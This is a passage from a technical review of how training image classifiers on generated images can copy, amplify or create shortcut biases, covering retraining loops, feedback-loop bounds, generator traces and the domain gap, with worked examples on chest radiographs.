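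This is copying without strengthening, which other work makes plausible. Ghate and Slaughter (2025) compared 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* and found that the choice of training data predicts a model's bias. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes diffusion models trained separately on different image collections. A classifier identified the source collection of generated images almost as accurately as that of real images, so the generators had reproduced what distinguishes the collections.

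The captions probably also kept the generated images close to the source. Many of them specify gender, as in "senior man with a mustache". Roos and colleagues used the short prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", which leaves gender to be determined by Stable Diffusion's learned associations. A developer who generates images from short prompts should therefore expect more change than Chen and colleagues saw.

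Their other explanation is that blurred faces hide gender and age. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often smears faces when it draws several people, and a model can't learn to associate gender or age with anything if the images don't show them. This could account for the shrinking gender gaps. They illustrated this explanation with examples but did not test it, which they could have done, for example, by repeating the training with only images that have sharp faces. They also did not count how often each attribute appeared in the generated images, which would have tested the first explanation.

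If the generator merely matched the dataset's own skew, a better generator should give much the same results. But if blur caused the reductions, they should disappear once generators draw faces properly. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a defect that later models may not have.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer generator and published the results. The closest study is *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), which replaces COCO images with images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. But it uses them as examples in a model's prompt, not as training data, so it doesn't show what a model would inherit from training on them. Newer generators produce better-looking images, but these don't necessarily make better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examines why recent text-to-image models still fall short as sources of training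 data, and identifies distorted texture, structure and fine detail, along with a loss of diversity, as the likely causes. The effect of scale is also unknown, since CLIP's original training set was more than a hundred times larger than the one Chen and colleagues used.

### Retraining for up to ten rounds

Chen and colleagues replaced images only once. In practice, the next generator may also learn from generated images, and small changes could then accumulate. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. A generator learns from a dataset and produces new images, which are added to the original ones. A classifier and a fresh copy of the generator then train on the mixture, and the new generator produces the images for the next round. To limit the dataset's size, they keep at most the three most recent batches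 of generated images.

They also removed poor images, partly by hand and partly by discarding those that CLIP and the previous round's classifier were most uncertain about. The uncertainty filter could itself affect shortcuts. A classifier that relies on chest drains is likely to be less certain about a pneumothorax without one, so the filter may remove the images that conflict with the shortcut, which the training set needs most.

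The simplest test ran for ten rounds on Colorized MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red, green or blue, with GANs as generators. The colours were evenly spread in one version and uneven in the other. Uneven colours amount to a shortcut only if the proportions differ from digit to digit. Accuracy and the average gaps between colour groups improved slightly in both versions. Accuracy on the weakest groups, which is closer to the measure that matters for shortcuts, was erratic. VGG-19, a large image classifier, improved on those groups when the colours were even and got much worse when they were uneven, while the smaller AlexNet did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the initial imbalance did not make the loop noticeably more harmful. This conclusion fits the averages, but it fits VGG-19's results on the weakest groups less well.

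CIFAR-20/100 merges the 100 classes of a standard image set into 20, and the five original classes within each are its groups. On this dataset, accuracy fell over the rounds, by up to 20% for LeNet, the smallest network. Yet the gaps between groups narrowed for all the models on two of the three measures. A gap can narrow even when every group does worse. For example, if poor training images reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70% in one group and from 60% to 55% in another, the gap halves. VGG-19 showed this pattern, with falling accuracy and more equal groups.

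Models that began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, deteriorated faster than models trained from scratch. More of them lost accuracy and became less even across groups. ResNet-50 held up on its weakest groups when trained from scratch but declined substantially when pretrained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are more susceptible to bias in the generated images. The pretrained models also started from a much higher accuracy, though, and so had more to lose, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities. (Whether fine-tuning removes a bias acquired in pretraining is another matter.)

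### Did the models stop relying on the background?

The most direct result on shortcuts comes from Hard ImageNet, a dataset of 15 object classes, each of which nearly always appears in the same surroundings. A classifier can therefore often identify the object from the background alone. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset, ran the loop for four rounds and found that all the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

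The evidence is a masking test with three versions. One paints the object's pixels grey, which leaves its outline visible. Another paints over the whole rectangle around the object, which removes the outline too. The third fills the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the image. If a classifier's accuracy barely drops when the object is gone, it must have been using the background, while a large drop means that it needed the object. Over the rounds, the drops suggested that the classifiers came to depend more on the object.

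Falling accuracy seems unlikely to explain the reduced reliance on the background. Most of the larger classifiers did become less accurate over the rounds, but a uniform loss of accuracy would make them appear to rely on the background more. For example, if a classifier scores 90% on whole images and 60% on masked ones, the drop is 30 points. If both scores fall by a tenth, to 81% and 54%, the drop shrinks to 27 points, and the classifier seems to rely on the background slightly more. The smaller classifiers' reliance on the background also fell, even though their accuracy rose in the first two rounds and then stayed at or slightly above its original level.

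Poor image quality is a more serious candidate explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from real and generated images. A lower value means a closer match. The FID was 57.6 in the first round and 50.9 in the second, then jumped to 186.4 in the third and was still 118.8 in the fourth. The backgrounds in the last two rounds may have been too distorted to be a useful cue. Bad images can't be the whole reason if reliance on the background was already falling in the first two rounds, but Zhang and colleagues describe one overall tendency and do not separate the rounds before the jump from those after it. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that poor images may reduce bias by adding noise.

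Even if image quality played no part, the masking test shows only what a classifier can do with the background alone. A classifier that no longer recognizes the backgrounds will fail the test, whether or not it has learned anything more about the objects. Showing a shift towards the core feature would require keeping the object and changing the surroundings, for example by testing on images of skis in a living room.

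Degraded images may not always weaken a shortcut. In its review of earlier studies, *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) lists blur, homogenisation and magnified artefacts among the effects of repeated retraining. Blur can hide a cue, as it may have done with the faces in Chen and colleagues' images. Homogenisation removes rare images, and in a dataset with a strong shortcut those are the images that conflict with it, so their loss could strengthen the shortcut.

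### A conjectured formula

Zhang and colleagues end with a formula for how bias develops from one round to the next. With the constants renamed for clarity, it is

B(t+1) = (1 − γ) · [1 + c_D + c_Q · (1 − q) + c_U · u] · B(t)

B(t) is the model's bias in round t, and γ is its architecture's capacity to resist bias. The constant c_D is the bias built into the dataset, q is the quality of the generated images (1 is perfect), and u is the generator's tendency to overproduce common images. The constants c_Q and c_U set how much quality and overproduction matter. Bias grows if the factor multiplying B(t) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

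They call the formula a conjecture, and they did not estimate its constants from their experiments or use it to predict a result. It illustrates how small differences can decide whether bias grows or shrinks. If the expression in square brackets equals 1.25 and γ = 0.15, bias grows by about 6% a round and is 83% higher after ten rounds. With γ = 0.25, it falls by about 6% a round and has nearly halved after ten.

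The formula also fits the team's own findings poorly in places. If c_Q is positive, poor images increase bias, but the suggestion that noise reduces bias requires a negative c_Q. Zhang and colleagues assign large networks such as VGG-19 a high γ, yet VGG-19 was the network whose weakest groups suffered on the unevenly coloured digits. And the formula has no term for the amount of real data in the mixture, which matters a great deal in the mathematical work on such loops.

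### When a feedback loop is stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit on how far bias can drift in a related kind of loop. In this loop, people upload photographs, and some let a tagging model label them. The next version of the model trains on everything uploaded so far. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples labeled by the current model.

The result depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training procedure is consistently calibrated with error δ if a chosen measure of bias, such as the share of images labelled "female", differs on average by at most δ between the trained model's predictions and its training data. This must hold for every way of labelling the same kind of images, because the labels change as the loop runs.

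Their example is a set of photographs of women in hospitals, in which nothing shows whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most probable answer labels all of them nurses, so its calibration error is a third. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time has no calibration error, but it is right less often.

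The theorem states that the bias of the model's predictions never differs from that of the human labels by more than

(m + k) / m · δ

provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does. One can see where the expression comes from by asking when the loop would settle. Let b be the excess bias in the training data. The model adds at most δ, so its own labels have an excess of b + δ, while new human labels have none. The loop settles when new data are as biased as old data, that is, when b = k/(m + k) · (b + δ). Solving this gives b = kδ/m, and adding the model's own δ gives (m + k)/m · δ. If half of the new labels come from the model, the calibration error can at most double. If 80% do, it can grow fivefold, and without any new human labels there is no limit.

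Taori and Hashimoto tested the prediction with both of these shares. They first used CIFAR-style images, half of which showed dogs, and tracked how often the classifier predicted "dog". Over 90 rounds, that rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 0.3 points with 50%. Classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to divide their answers on uncertain cases in roughly the same proportions as the training labels, which keeps δ small.

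The outcome was very different on imSitu, a dataset of people performing activities. The activities tested were those for which 60 to 80% of the people in the images were women, about 70% overall. The first model already predicted "female" for 90%, a calibration error of 20 points. Doubling that error puts the theorem's limit above 100%, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" for 97% with the larger share of model labels and for 95% with the smaller one. Predictions for activities with mostly men also became more male. A single model that greatly exaggerates a correlation is thus a warning that the feedback loop will keep amplifying it.

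In all of this work, only the labels feed back into training. The images always come from the same distribution, and the theorem relies on that. A diffusion model generated the CIFAR-style images, but only once, beforehand. When a generator produces the training data, the label is fixed and the image is new, so the images can drift in ways that a labelling loop doesn't allow, such as becoming blurred or losing rare cases altogether.

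The same arithmetic applies to ρ under stronger assumptions, because ρ is an average over images and mixes in the same way as the bias statistic. Suppose that real radiographs have a ρ of 0.90 and that every generator, whatever mixture it learns from, raises ρ by at most 0.02. If half of each new batch is real, ρ in the generated images would stay at or below 0.94, but if only a fifth is real, it could reach 1.00. Nobody has shown that a generator stays within this limit round after round, and high guidance or a change in the other sampling settings can push it past the limit immediately. Limiting ρ also does not limit how strongly the downstream model relies on the drain.

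Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop in which each new generator trains on all the real and generated data so far, and a fixed share α of every new batch is real. They proved that the distance between the generator's distribution and the real one shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of rounds and p describes how quickly the generator would learn from real data alone. If α is smaller than p, α determines the rate. Ignoring the constant and the logarithmic factor, the bound after 100 rounds is then 0.1 if α is 0.5, but about 0.63 if α is 0.1.

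For shortcuts, Wang and colleagues' corollary about biased data matters more than the rate. If the real images always come from the same biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution. In the drain example, ρ would settle at 0.90. It would approach 0.50 only if later real images were less and less biased. They tested this case on simple one-dimensional distributions. Their experiment with a diffusion model on handwritten digits tracked only FID, which improved whenever some of the data were real, while training without real data led to collapse.

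Bias has grown in training loops that lacked enough real data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that when medical image generators were trained on generated images, the share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation, and ages clustered around 60. This change in who appears in the images becomes a shortcut only if sex or age also predicts the diagnosis. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, likewise found that training on the outputs of earlier models reduces both accuracy and fairness.

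These findings do not directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who anchored the loop by keeping the original images in every round. But they make it risky to treat stable image quality as evidence that nothing else is going wrong. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found that bias in language models can rise before the usual signs of collapse appear. If image generators behave the same way, FID would be a poor early warning of bias.

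### Generators also pass on the core feature

Most of the reductions in bias described so far have explanations such as blur or a general decline in performance. A better reason why training on generated images might not lead to a shortcut is that class-conditional generators represent the core feature as well. Once an ordinary classifier can label most images correctly from the chest drain, its loss on them is close to zero, so training on them no longer teaches it to use the lung. A generator's loss still penalizes a badly drawn lung, even when the image includes a drain.

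Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by turning such generators into classifiers. To classify an image, they add noise to it, ask the diffusion model to remove the noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% with this method and 32.2% with an ordinary classifier. Both models were trained from scratch, which is why the second figure is so much lower than in studies that start from pretrained networks. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test hospital differs from the training hospitals, accuracy was 90.8% with the diffusion model and 78.3% with the ordinary classifier.

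They also compared the two approaches on artificial data with a ρ of 0.90, in which the core feature alone could separate the classes perfectly. The generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while the ordinary one gave it considerable weight until it had been trained on thousands. When they made the core feature four times as variable, however, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one. It favours whichever feature is most consistent within a class. This is worrying for pneumothorax, because a drain looks much the same in every patient while the edge of the lung varies.

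Li and colleagues tested only the generator. A classifier trained on its images can still rely on the easier feature, as Ciranni and colleagues' bias amplifier did with the Waterbirds backgrounds. The core feature helps downstream only if someone removes the shortcut's advantage.

### Generating images to break a correlation

One way to do that is to generate the missing images. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCGS, a method that does this without anyone having to name the shortcut. Suppose the training photographs often show cats on beds and rarely dogs on beds. An ordinary classifier will tend to mistake a dog on a bed for a cat. SCGS collects such mistakes from the training set, groups similar ones and takes a sample from each group. It then uses Grad-CAM++, which highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction,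 to find what led to the wrong answer. If that was the bed, SCGS keeps the bed and has Stable Diffusion redraw the rest of the image with the prompt "dog". It then adds the new images to the training set and retrains the classifier.

They tested the method on MetaShift (cats and dogs with typical furniture), on Waterbirds and on CelebA (faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut). The figures are worst-group accuracies:

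| Training method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| SCGS without the masks | 68.8% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| SCGS | 75.3% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| JTT | 66.2% | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| JTT with SCGS | 78.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |

SCGS improved on ordinary training in all three cases. For CelebA, the paper's text gives the gain as 9.7 points, but its results table implies 24. Redrawing the misclassified images without masks produced part of the benefit, probably because most of those images already conflict with the shortcut.

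JTT, short for "Just Train Twice", gives extra weight to the real images that a first classifier got wrong and generates no new ones. On Waterbirds and CelebA it did much better than SCGS alone, and adding SCGS to it gained only one or two points. Generated images made a large difference on MetaShift, which has 1,664 images and therefore few conflicting ones to reweight. Li, Nie and colleagues note that SCGS helps less when the dataset is large.

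*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion to generate face images separately for each group. This requires group labels, which SCGS does not need, but it lets the developer control how many images each group gets.

In an SCGS image, the bed consists of real pixels and the dog is generated, so the classifier learns the core feature partly from Stable Diffusion's images of dogs. The risk is low for dogs, which Stable Diffusion draws well. For a pneumothorax, the same procedure would keep the chest drain or its absence and generate the faint edge of the collapsed lung, which is the part the generator is most likely to get wrong.

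## The view that generators add shortcuts of their own

Adding generated images to a training set can create a shortcut, even if the generator has not copied one from its own training data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real radiographs without pneumothorax and 100 with it, and a developer balances the classes by adding 900 generated images with pneumothorax. A model that can recognize generated images could then learn to report pneumothorax in every generated image and in no real one, which would be correct for 1,900 of the 2,000 training images. This model would never report a pneumothorax in the hospital, where every radiograph is real.

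The new shortcut has a ρ of 0.95, although the hospital's own images contained no such correlation. It does harm only if generated images carry traces that a network can detect and the network uses those traces in place of the core feature. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) gives this as one possible reason generated scans can make a tumour classifier worse, and predicts that the risk will grow with the share of generated images.

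### Where the traces come from

Stable Diffusion and many similar generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands to full size. Each generator uses the same decoder for every image, whatever its content. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) isolates the decoder's contribution by compressing real photographs and expanding them again, with no denoising in between. The reconstructions show the same scenes as the originals but carry the decoder's traces, so they can be used to train detectors of generated images. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) re-examined this method and found that the reconstructions had taken on the high-frequency features (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels) of the generator's own images. These features differed somewhat between decoders.

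People rarely notice such fine patterns, but networks can learn them quickly. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built four artificial datasets. In each, one class contained frequencies from a single band, and the band differed between datasets. ResNet-18 generally learned to recognize that class first, even when its frequencies came from the highest band. A decoder's trace also appears in every generated image, so it is probably highly "available", in Hermann and colleagues' terms.

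### Digits and heart scans

*Synthetic Simplicity* (Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers use the source of an image in this way by varying how well the source predicted the label. In the first class, a share α of the training images is real and the rest are generated. In the second class, these shares are swapped. At α = 1, the first class is entirely real and the second entirely generated, and at α = 0 it is the other way round. At α = 0.5, both classes are half real, so the source does not predict the label. The shortcut strength ρ is the larger of α and 1 − α.

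In one test, a simple convolutional network had to distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 4 from MNIST after training on 6,000 images of each. In the other, a ResNet-18 had to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber views in echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart, from the public CAMUS collection. It trained on 400 images of each view. Diffusion models produced the generated images in both tests. The test sets contained 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images of each digit, and 100 real and 100 generated images of each heart view.

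At α = 1, the second network trained only on real two-chamber views and generated four-chamber views. It did well on new images of those two kinds, but its accuracy was near zero on real four-chamber views and generated two-chamber views. At α = 0, it failed on real two-chamber views and generated four-chamber views instead. The digits showed a similar pattern. Near α = 0.5, the effect vanished, and small changes in α barely affected accuracy.

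The near-zero scores are strong evidence of a shortcut. The network labelled almost all the real four-chamber views as two-chamber views, the class whose training images were real. If it had been guessing because real four-chamber views were unfamiliar, it would have been right about half the time. Babu and colleagues did not identify which property of the images the network used, so it may have been a visible difference in texture rather than a hidden trace.

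The experiment provides weaker evidence about milder mixtures. At α = 1, the source and the number of chambers both predict the label perfectly, so the result shows only which of two equally good cues the network learned, not that it would favor the source over a better predictor. With 100 test images per group, sampling error can't explain a score near zero, but a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Babu and colleagues present their results only as plots and report no repeated training runs, so the exact shape of the curves between the extremes is uncertain.

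Accuracy fell more suddenly on the echocardiograms than on the digits as α moved away from the middle. Babu and colleagues suggest that a harder task makes the network rely more on the easier cue, and conclude that the problem is more severe in medicine. This is plausible, but the two tests used different networks, generators and amounts of data. At α = 0.9, the digit training set has 1,200 images that conflict with the shortcut, while the echocardiogram set has only 80. Having so few counterexamples could have caused the sudden drop even if the two tasks were equally hard.

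### Why an ordinary validation split hides the failure

Developers usually validate a model on a random split of its dataset, which shares the dataset's shortcuts. A model that used only the source would score 100% on that split at α = 1 and 90% at α = 0.9. On real echocardiograms, the same model would get every two-chamber view right and every four-chamber view wrong.

Validating on real images of both classes exposes the problem. In the pneumothorax example, the developer could set aside 50 of the 100 real pneumothorax images and would see that the model detects none of them. A developer who has no real images of a class cannot do this, but can run a partial check by generating images of the other class. If the model classifies generated images of healthy lungs as pneumothorax, it is probably relying on whether an image is real or generated.

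### Genuine and tampered security labels

*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) describes a larger experiment on security labels that customers scan with a phone to check whether a product is genuine. Peeling off a label exposes a diagonal grid called the VOID pattern, which a classifier has to detect. The training data contained about 240,000 real scans of intact labels and 20,000 of labels with the VOID pattern.

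They compared two generators that turn a factory photograph of a label into a realistic phone scan. BicycleGAN is a GAN, and Palette is a diffusion model. They trained each generator separately for intact and VOID labels, then trained an EfficientNet-B0 classifier on different combinations of real and generated scans. All the test scans were real, and the results are averages over five training runs:

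| Intact labels in training | VOID labels in training | Accuracy on intact labels | Accuracy on VOID labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% |

These figures are for images cropped to the hologram at the centre of the label. With full images, the combination of BicycleGAN and real scans did even worse, and the classifier labelled nearly every test scan VOID.

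Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the classifiers trained on mixed data had mainly learned to tell real scans from generated ones. All the real training scans in the mixtures were VOID, so the classifiers tended to label any real scan VOID. Replacing those scans with generated ones raised accuracy on intact labels from 12% to 99% with BicycleGAN and from 42% to 88% with Palette. A domain gap alone can't explain the lower accuracy with mixed data, because the replacement made the training data less realistic.

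Palette's images were closer to the real ones, with an FID of about 11 for both classes, compared with 23 and 36 for BicycleGAN. This may be why its mixture did less damage, but the classifier still rejected more than half of the intact labels. (The paper gives this mixture an average accuracy of 76%, although its figures for the two classes average 69%.)

### Why the traces were hard to remove

Wimmer and colleagues then looked for the traces in the frequency spectrum. For each generator and class, they took n = 5,000 generated scans Sᵢ and as many real scans Rᵢ, and calculated what they call a fingerprint:

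fingerprint = (1/n) · Σ log |F(Sᵢ)| − (1/n) · Σ log |F(Rᵢ)|

F is the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into its frequencies. A perfect generator would give values close to zero everywhere. BicycleGAN's fingerprints had a clear grid pattern, probably from the operation it uses to enlarge images inside the network. Palette's grid was fainter, but its fingerprints contained other repeating patterns.

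They tried two methods that earlier researchers had used to evade detectors of fake images. One subtracts the average spectral difference from every generated image, and the other removes the peaks in the spectrum. In the mixture of BicycleGAN and real scans, the average of the two class accuracies went from 56% to 62% with subtraction and to 51% with peak removal. When both classes came from BicycleGAN, it fell from 83% to 81% and 57%. When both came from Palette, it fell from 81% to 65% and 56%. (For the mixture of Palette and real scans, the paper lists the same results after removal as for BicycleGAN, which looks like a copying error.)

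The fingerprints had hardly changed. Subtraction reduced the peaks only slightly, and peak removal also altered the images' colours and brightness. An average captures only what the images have in common, so subtracting it leaves any trace that varies between images. Altering only the generated images may also give them a new distinguishing mark. An already trained detector can't adapt to such changes, but a classifier trained on the altered images can learn whatever difference remains.

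### Artifacts and missing visual content

A generator's traces can also do harm without predicting the label. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from LAION-2B, the generator's training set. They fine-tuned a CLIP model separately on each kind, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify aircraft types from the model's features. Accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after using as many real ones.

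Artifacts in the generated images, such as blurred edges, could account for the 14-point gap, and so could errors in how the images depict their subjects. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, for example, but generated A320s often had the wrong number or arrangement of engines. To separate the two causes, Geng and colleagues introduced artifacts into the real images by adding noise of strength γ, between 0 and 1, and having Stable Diffusion remove it. At a low γ, the scene stays the same but picks up the generator's artifacts, and at a high γ, the generator redraws much of the image.

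Every strength they tried reduced accuracy on aircraft types, but accuracy on ImageNet, which mostly requires telling apart broader categories, did not fall significantly until γ reached about 0.5. At that strength the aircraft images were full of artifacts but still had the right engines, and training on them worked clearly better than training on fully generated images. Missing or incorrect content must therefore explain much of the gap. From γ = 0.6 the process also damaged the engines and wheels, yet the images remained more useful than fully generated ones. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the images kept the composition of the real photographs.

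The separation is less clean when the core feature is a small detail. Blurring a wheel may remove the evidence needed to identify an aircraft type, while a slightly blurred cat is still recognizable. This could be why aircraft accuracy suffered at lower artifact strengths. The faint lung edge in a pneumothorax is also a small detail, so even mild artifacts could destroy it. Geng and colleagues added the artifacts equally to all classes, so their experiment does not demonstrate a shortcut, but it does show that artifacts can do harm even when every class has them.

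### Do newer generators still leave traces?

Networks can still tell images made by recent generators from real ones very reliably, at least when they have trained on examples. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with three large models from late 2025, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. They reduced the images from 512 × 512 to 32 × 32 pixels and fine-tuned 17 networks to tell them from real CIFAR-10 images. All 17 were between 97% and 99.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to between 79% and 96% when the generated images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which the networks had not seen in training.

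This drop matters for detecting fake images from unknown generators, but it does little to prevent shortcuts, because a downstream model only has to recognize the generator used for its own training set. Even with the unfamiliar generator, every network had an AUC of at least 0.98, which means it still ranked generated images above real ones almost perfectly. Most of the errors came from a badly placed threshold.

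It is less certain that the networks relied on traces left by the generators. Khan and colleagues resized only the generated images, and their prompts asked for a single subject in sharp focus, which not every CIFAR-10 photograph shows. A network could have learned to recognize the resizing or the composition. Either would also help with images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which were made from the same prompts and resized the same way. This is still a warning for developers, because any processing applied to only one source can become a shortcut.

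Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*. They trained EDM, an older diffusion model, from scratch on CIFAR-10 itself. A ResNet-110 could distinguish EDM's images from real ones with over 98% accuracy, yet adding EDM images to all the classes improved ordinary classification. On a set of blood cell images, adding four times as many generated images as real ones raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%. A trace that a network can easily detect may therefore do little harm if it doesn't predict the label.

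*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reports that generated images help most when classifiers detect only a small discrepancy from real data, and help little or do harm when the discrepancy is large. It is therefore sensible to measure how well a network can separate generated from real images, but this can't show whether a model trained on them will use the difference as a shortcut. Khan and colleagues did not train a classifier on data in which the source predicted the label, so it remains an inference that the traces of the newest generators would displace a core feature, as in the echocardiogram test.

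### Equal shares of generated images in every class

Babu and colleagues recommend balancing real and generated images across the classes, as at α = 0.5. The classes need the same share of generated images, not just the same number. If one class has 1,000 real images and another has 100, adding 1,000 generated images to each makes the first class 50% generated and the second 91%, so whether an image is real or generated still predicts its label.

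Giving every class the same share of generated images conflicts with a common reason for generating them, which is to even out the classes. If the developer keeps all the real images, the classes stay as unequal as before. In the pneumothorax example, there would still be ten images without pneumothorax for every one with it. The developer can discard real images of the larger class, or keep the imbalance and show the model the smaller class more often during training. Wimmer and colleagues used such weighted sampling for their security labels, although not to balance the sources.

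Equal shares also don't guarantee success when the real images already contain a shortcut, because the model can combine that shortcut with the source. Qraitem and colleagues, who proved that such a correlation remains, also measured its practical importance on SpuCo Animals, a set of dogs and birds with typical backgrounds. The figures below are worst-group accuracies on real images, averaged over shortcut strengths from 0.95 to 0.999:

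| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9% |
| Real images mixed with generated ones that even out the groups | 59.5% |
| Balanced generated images first, then real images | 72.6% |
| Real images first, then balanced generated images | 59.6% |

Mixing the sources helped considerably, despite the remaining correlation. Training on the generated images first and then the real ones worked better, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to the model never seeing both sources together. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because the reverse order also keeps the sources apart and did no better than the best mixture. Finishing on real images seems to matter as well.

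Another problem arises if the traces differ between classes within the generated images. Wimmer and colleagues found different fingerprints for intact and VOID labels with both of their generators, probably because they trained a separate model for each class. Others do the same. For example, *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures* (2026) trains one GAN on benign image patches and another on malignant ones.

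Suppose each class has 500 real and 500 generated images, with a different generator used for each of the two classes. The model can no longer predict the label from whether an image is generated, but it can label all 1,000 generated images by recognizing which generator made them. The 1,000 real images carry neither generator's trace, so the model still has to learn the core feature from them. It would probably not fail as badly as the echocardiogram network did at α = 1, but it might learn little from the generated images.

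A model trained only on generated images could in principle rely on the two traces alone. Wimmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the weaker results of their fully generated training sets. But a classifier that relied only on the traces would perform at chance on real labels, and theirs averaged 81 to 83%, compared with 91% for those trained on real data, so they must have learned a good deal about the VOID pattern itself. The weaker results may also have other causes. BicycleGAN never drew a VOID pattern that covered only a small part of the label, and Palette had largely memorised its VOID training images. The evidence for harm from class-specific traces is therefore much weaker than the evidence for harm from mixing a real class with a generated one.

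Using one generator for all the classes should reduce the risk because the images then share a decoder, although the class label could still affect the traces. Geng and colleagues' technique suggests a way to check whether a classifier relies on the traces of separate generators. One could add a little noise to real radiographs of healthy lungs and have the pneumothorax generator remove it, keeping γ too low to change the anatomy. If the classifier labelled these images as pneumothorax, but not the same radiographs processed by the healthy-lung generator, it would be responding to the pneumothorax generator's trace.

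## Whether domain gap and label noise hide a shortcut or make it worse

The domain gap between generated and real images could hide a shortcut or make it worse. A model trained only on generated radiographs might learn to use chest drains as a cue for collapsed lungs. If the generator renders drains too thick or too smooth, the model may fail to recognize real ones, and the shortcut will have little effect in a hospital. But if the generator renders collapsed lungs badly, the drain may be the only cue that still works on real images.

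Suppose a model scores each radiograph by adding two numbers. The lung contributes 2 points for or against pneumothorax, and the drain contributes 1. On generated images, the lung determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. But suppose real lungs look so different from generated ones that they produce only 40% of their usual score, while real drains produce 90%. The lung then contributes 0.8 points and the drain 0.9, so the drain determines the prediction when they disagree, even though the model learned to give the lung more weight. If real drains produced only 30% of their usual score, the shortcut would almost never matter.

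A domain gap can hide a shortcut or make it worse, depending on whether the shortcut or the intended cue weakens more between generated and real images. Most studies have measured only the overall size of the gap, which doesn't show this.

### How large the gap is

Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on three small versions of ImageNet, each with 1,000 classes and 128 images per class. One version had real images, one had images from the diffusion model ADM, and one had images from the GAN StyleGAN-XL.

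| Training images | Accuracy on the training images | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.8% | 57.7% |
| ADM | 99.7% | 43.8% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 99.99% | 31.6% |

All three classifiers fitted their training images almost perfectly, so little in the first column is specific to generated images. With so few images, even real training data gave only 57.7%. Compared with that baseline, ADM is about 14 points lower and StyleGAN-XL about 26 points lower.

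The classifier trained on real images showed no such loss when tested on generated ones. It got 71% of them right, a higher share than for new real images. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that generated images are mostly typical, undistorted examples of their class. They see missing content as the main defect, because generators rarely draw unusual combinations such as a car in the sea.

A test on CIFAR-10 supports this. Researchers sorted images generated by another diffusion model, LSGM, by how hard they were for a classifier trained on real images to classify, then added either the easier or the harder half to 45,000 real training images. The harder half raised accuracy by 0.70 percentage points and the easier half by only 0.19. With StyleGAN-XL, the gains were 0.17 points for the harder half and 0.11 for the easier half.

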